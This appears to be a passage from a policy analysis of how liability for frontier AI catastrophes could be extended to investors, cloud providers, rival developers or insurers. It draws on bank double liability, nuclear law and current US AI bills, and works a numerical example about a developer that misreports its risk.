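Liability in proportion to holdings has no upper limit. If the accident did $900bn of harm, the fund with $2bn of shares would owe $60bn. A legislature could instead cap each backer's liability at a multiple of its stake. It could do the same for lenders and compute providers, using a multiple of the loan or contract's value.

US bank shareholders had such a cap on their liability until the 1930s. If a national bank failed, they could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. Some tried to sell when a bank looked weak, so under a 1913 law anyone who sold in the 60 days before a failure stayed liable if the buyer could not pay. Historians estimate that receivers collected about half of what shareholders owed. The economist Richard Grossman found that banks under this double liability took fewer risks than banks without it, except during widespread financial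 crises. Many of those shareholders lived near their bank and were easy to find, which would not be true of a frontier developer's shareholders.

The multiple might not need to be very high. In the running example, the $0.5bn safety measure becomes worthwhile once backers have $20bn at risk on top of the developer's own $30bn. If the backers had committed $12bn in total, any multiple above about 1.7 would be enough, provided they could check that the developer had taken the measure.

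Another option is to make every investor with at least, say, 10% of the shares liable, whether or not they help run the developer. This resembles the EU's presumption about parent companies. The rule would spare small savers and target the investors most able to demand information. But an investor could stop at 9.9%, and five funds with 9.9% each would probably monitor the developer less than one fund with half the shares. A charge that rises smoothly with the stake avoids that problem.

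### Charging backers for what they could have known

Holding a backer liable when the developer deceived it may seem unfair, so a legislature could limit liability to misreports that the backer knew about or could have discovered. Section 11's due-diligence defence already works roughly like this for underwriters.

It is hard to decide what a backer could have discovered. If courts ask only what its contract allowed it to see, a backer can protect itself by signing a contract that lets it see nothing. It could not use ignorance as a defence if courts instead asked what a careful backer of its size would have demanded to see.

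Rules that base liability on a backer's involvement have a similar weakness. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills for US states. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes but exempt investors and lenders unless they exercise "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. An investor could therefore require a particular test as a condition of investing and remain exempt.

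A cloud provider would have less freedom. The bill lists it as exempt only if it does not "direct or materially shape" the model's design, training, evaluation or release. A provider that required an extra test as a condition of service would arguably be shaping the evaluation. It might still avoid liability, because another clause makes only developers liable under the bill, but a cautious lawyer could advise against requiring the test. The bill could remove that doubt by listing protected acts, as Congress did for lenders in 1996.

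The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) makes developers, deployers and distributors jointly liable for a defective model, and a company that hosts the model for others in the course of business counts as a distributor. When courts divide the damages, they must consider each company's access to information about the model's risks. A host that knew more might therefore pay a larger share, but staying ignorant would save it very little if the developer is bankrupt. Victims can then collect all the damages from the host, whatever its share, as long as its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm.

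### A fund and a cloud provider

Suppose a fund owns $2bn of the developer's shares, and a cloud provider has a $10bn hosting contract with it. The developer skips the $0.5bn safety measure, which would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, and falsely reports the risk as 1%. Either backer could discover this by spending $50m on a review of the test results. That backer would then make the developer correct the report, and the regulator would insist on the measure.

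Under a size rule, each backer owes three times its stake or contract after an accident, so the fund owes $6bn and the provider $30bn. Under a knowledge rule, each owes the same amount, but only if a court finds that it could have discovered that the report was false. The chance of that finding is 80% if the backer had a right to see the test results and 5% if it did not. A backer that gets the report corrected owes nothing.

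| What the backer does | Fund's expected cost | Cloud provider's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Size rule: does not check | $120m | $600m |
| Size rule: checks | $110m | $350m |
| Knowledge rule: has access but does not check | $96m | $480m |
| Knowledge rule: checks | $50m | $50m |
| Knowledge rule: gives up access | $6m | $30m |

Under the size rule, both backers do best by checking, but the fund gains only slightly from it. The fund might prefer to wait for the provider to check, since the lower risk would benefit them both. Under the knowledge rule, both backers do best by giving up their right to see the results.

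The knowledge rule works much better if the court asks what a careful backer would have demanded. Giving up access would then cost the fund $96m and the provider $480m, so both would check. The fund might convince a court that the developer would have refused such a small investor, but a provider with a $10bn contract could hardly make that argument.

The size rule also provides victims with $36bn towards the $90bn of harm even if everyone was honest, whereas under the knowledge rule backers pay nothing unless there was a misreport. But the size rule adds 6% of the stake or contract to each backer's expected costs. Backers would pass much of this on to the developer, which could weaken the developer's reason to take precautions that nobody can see, as in Pitchford's model.

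### Making rival developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers, rather than its backers, should have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on the state guaranty associations through which US insurers pay the claims of an insurer that fails.

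Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests a formula based on the rival's computing power, the number of parameters in its models, and its revenue from AI products, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses formulas to charge banks for deposit insurance. If $90bn went unpaid and three rivals had risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, they would owe $45bn, $27bn and $18bn.

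Friedman wants the formula to reward safer firms, but these inputs mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would still owe the same amount. The formula could include each developer's own risk estimates, but then reporting a low risk would reduce what a developer pays, giving it another reason to misreport. Computing power is a weaker indicator of danger than those estimates, but it is harder to fake.

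#### The exhaustion threshold

Spreading the cost of an accident can create moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when others bear part of the loss. Friedman's simplest answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has used up everything it has.

Friedman worries, however, that this could destroy a developer on the verge of a major safety breakthrough, or let less scrupulous companies buy its assets and hire its staff. Rivals could instead start paying once damages passed a fixed sum or a set percentage of the developer's capacity to pay, or when an official decided they should. To limit moral hazard, the developer might have to repay its rivals over time and lose access to government grants. The official would face a hard choice, since any failing developer could say a breakthrough was close.

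With the exhaustion threshold, the scheme gives the developer no new reason to be careful. An accident would already cost it everything, so the $0.5bn measure is still worth only $0.3bn to it. Any new incentive has to come from its rivals, whose expected bill would fall by 1% of $90bn, or $0.9bn, if the developer took the measure. They could afford to pay the missing $0.2bn, but this would reward developers for threatening to be careless.

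Friedman expects rivals to respond more practically. They might share tools for detecting dangerous model behaviour, agree on outside audits, or form a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done. The mutual could offer more cover to members that met higher safety standards. Friedman also points out that the public already bears the moral hazard when a developer cannot pay. If rivals bore it instead, they would have more reason to object to reckless behaviour.

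#### Watching a competitor

Rival developers are better able than a bank to judge whether a risk report is plausible, because they employ people who build similar models and can test any model that a competitor sells to the public. But they cannot see the competitor's internal tests or unreleased models and have no contractual right to, whereas a backer can make access a condition of its funding.

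Sharing safety information could also bring developers into conflict with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Friedman thinks courts would probably uphold genuine safety agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers direct sharing between companies legally risky and proposes that the government or a private governance body act as intermediary. An intermediary would also make it harder for the largest developers to agree on standards that mainly keep out newcomers.

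Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts holding the first developer liable. If they rarely do, its rivals have little to fear. The pool could also run short of money, because a catastrophe that bankrupted one developer might sharply reduce the value of the others.

### Protecting everyone except the developer

Nuclear law does almost the opposite of extending liability. When the US nuclear industry began in the 1950s, private insurers offered only $60m of cover per reactor, and manufacturers such as General Electric did not want to risk being liable for damage above that amount. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability and added $500m of government cover. Americans can in principle still sue a supplier, but the operator's cover pays on behalf of whoever is liable. Most other countries with nuclear power go further and let victims sue only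 the operator, which is liable even if it was not careless.

American nuclear law also includes something like Friedman's pool. After a serious accident, the operator of every large reactor in the country can owe up to around $160m per reactor towards the damages, which makes about $16bn available. Operators know in advance the most they could owe.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to buy insurance. Their liability would be exclusive, which implies that victims could not sue investors or cloud providers over the accident.

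Exclusive liability helps keep the risk insurable. Suppose insurers are willing to lose $20bn on a single accident. If the developer, its cloud provider, its chip supplier and its main investor could all be liable, the insurers might sell each of them $5bn of cover. If a court then held only the developer liable, victims would have just $5bn of insurance money to draw on. If only the developer can be liable, it can buy the whole $20bn of cover, and nobody has to spend years in court arguing over who should pay.

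Trout defends the cap because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. A cap well above the developer's wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore leave victims better off. Trout expects that raising the cap far beyond about $200bn would make developers scale back their activity rather than take more care.

Insurance might also correct for developers' overconfidence. Trout argues that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, because they move fastest. An insurer would charge them for the risk every year, before anything went wrong.

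#### Insurers as monitors

Under Trout's system, an insurer would do the monitoring that extended liability leaves to backers. Nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants and advise the operators. The industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer left as a result. An AI insurer with similar access could check a developer's public risk report against the developer's internal tests.

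Trout's 2025 article on regulation by insurance favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers the few leading developers for catastrophes. The law would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that covers no one else, because the risk would stay with the same company.

The amount of cover is the main obstacle. The $20bn needed to justify the safety measure in the running example is twice the largest liability policy that Weil described. Trout envisages government support for risks that private insurers cannot carry. Taxpayers would then be backing the developer, and officials would have to decide how much to charge for that support.

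#### What is lost if backers are exempt

Exclusive liability can prevent victims from recovering damages from suppliers. After the Fukushima disaster, thousands of people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the plant's reactors. A Tokyo court dismissed their case in 2016 because Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, solely liable. The operator could not pay the compensation by itself, so the government financed it and made Japan's other nuclear companies contribute. Those contributions resemble Friedman's scheme, but Japan introduced them after the accident, so they gave the companies no reason to monitor each other beforehand.

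Suppliers that are exempt from liability also have less reason to prevent harm, even when they are best placed to do so. If thieves stole a dangerous model because a cloud provider had neglected security, the developer and its insurer would pay the victims. The developer could demand a right to compensation in its contract with the provider, but a start-up might lack the bargaining power to get it.

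A 2010 Indian law let nuclear operators recover compensation from suppliers of defective equipment. American and French companies built no new reactors there afterward, although disagreements over price and land also held up their projects. India's parliament dropped the provision in December 2025.

The fund in the example can lose only its $2bn, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $20m to it and $1.2bn to society. Investors may reply that they already have enough to lose. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *A guide to crafting a liability regime* that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so the collapse of an unsafe AI market would hurt it. A long-lived fund probably does care more about safety than one that plans to sell next month, but it still can't lose more than its stake.

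A rule that exempts backers without requiring insurance gives up their money as a source of compensation and gains little. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill makes developers strictly liable and exempts passive backers, but it does not cap damages or require insurance. It also voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer. This clause is meant to stop developers from shifting liability to their customers, but read literally, it would also void an outside investor's guarantee and perhaps even an insurance policy.

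Exclusive liability also depends on who counts as the developer. Under a New York State Senate version of the state's reporting bill, a company that received all the rights to a model would take over its developer's duties. If liability for accidents moved the same way, a developer could sell its most dangerous model to a company with no assets. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this by keeping every frontier developer that contributed to the model liable.

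A legislature could protect backers from claims over accidents but hold them liable for misreports. An insurer would then pay accident victims, while an investor or cloud provider that knowingly spread a false safety claim would be liable for it. This rule would give backers no new reason to avoid ordinary safety reviews for fear of a $90bn bill, though a review that uncovered a misreport could still create evidence against them.

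### The designs side by side

| Design | Who pays besides the developer | What triggers payment | What the payer needs to observe | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shareholder liability | Every shareholder | Developer cannot pay for an accident | Enough to price the shares | Sell to owners beyond the courts' reach |
| Cap at a multiple of the stake | Investors, lenders and compute providers | Developer cannot pay for an accident | Enough to price the deal | Hold the stake through an empty subsidiary |
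| Liability above a set stake | Large investors | Developer cannot pay for an accident | Enough to price the deal | Stay just below the threshold |
| Liability for discoverable misreports | Any backer that knew or could have found out | A false report | Internal tests and risk estimates | Give up access, if the law allows that excuse |
| Friedman's pool | Rival developers | Damages exceed what the developer can pay | Rivals' safety practices | Develop models outside the pool's territory |
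| Exclusive liability with insurance | Insurer | A catastrophe or a near miss | Precautions, through inspections | Sell the model to an empty company |

Whichever design a legislature chose, the payer would need evidence other than the developer's own report.

### What legislatures are considering

The three main proposals before Congress for regulating frontier AI would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

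The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, contains the most ambitious liability rule of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The final text's definition of a developer would determine whether the rule could reach a parent company. If the rule reached only the developer, the judgment-proof problem would remain for the largest accidents.

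The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who sees the tests does not have to rely on the developer's report, so the developer has less to gain from misreporting. Another provision would let the government limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one of those inputs, so a cloud provider could lose business under such a limit even if the legal duty fell on its customer.

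The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to verify what developers do.

The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts affiliates' revenue and spending when deciding which developers are large. A developer qualifies if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $50m of revenue and spent at least $1bn on AI development over three years. The developer itself must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. The definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally it excludes a parent that owns the developer directly, which is presumably a drafting mistake.

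Under that text, the auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other. An investor therefore could not do the official audit, but it could make its funding conditional on seeing the results. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has separately given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If backers could read those audits, checking a risk report might cost them much less than the $50m in the example.

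Representative Lori Trahan, who leads the revised FRONTIER Act, has also drafted a liability bill, the CLAIM Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. As introduced in February, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Ball proposes protecting developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models if a government-authorised private body certifies that they meet a heightened standard of care. If a developer owes no damages, there is no shortfall for a backer, rival or insurer to cover.

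In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) considers tort liability inadequate for frontier AI and in some respects "actively perverse". He calls instead for government or neutral experts to investigate and reduce the risks in advance. The federal proposals are a step toward this, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.
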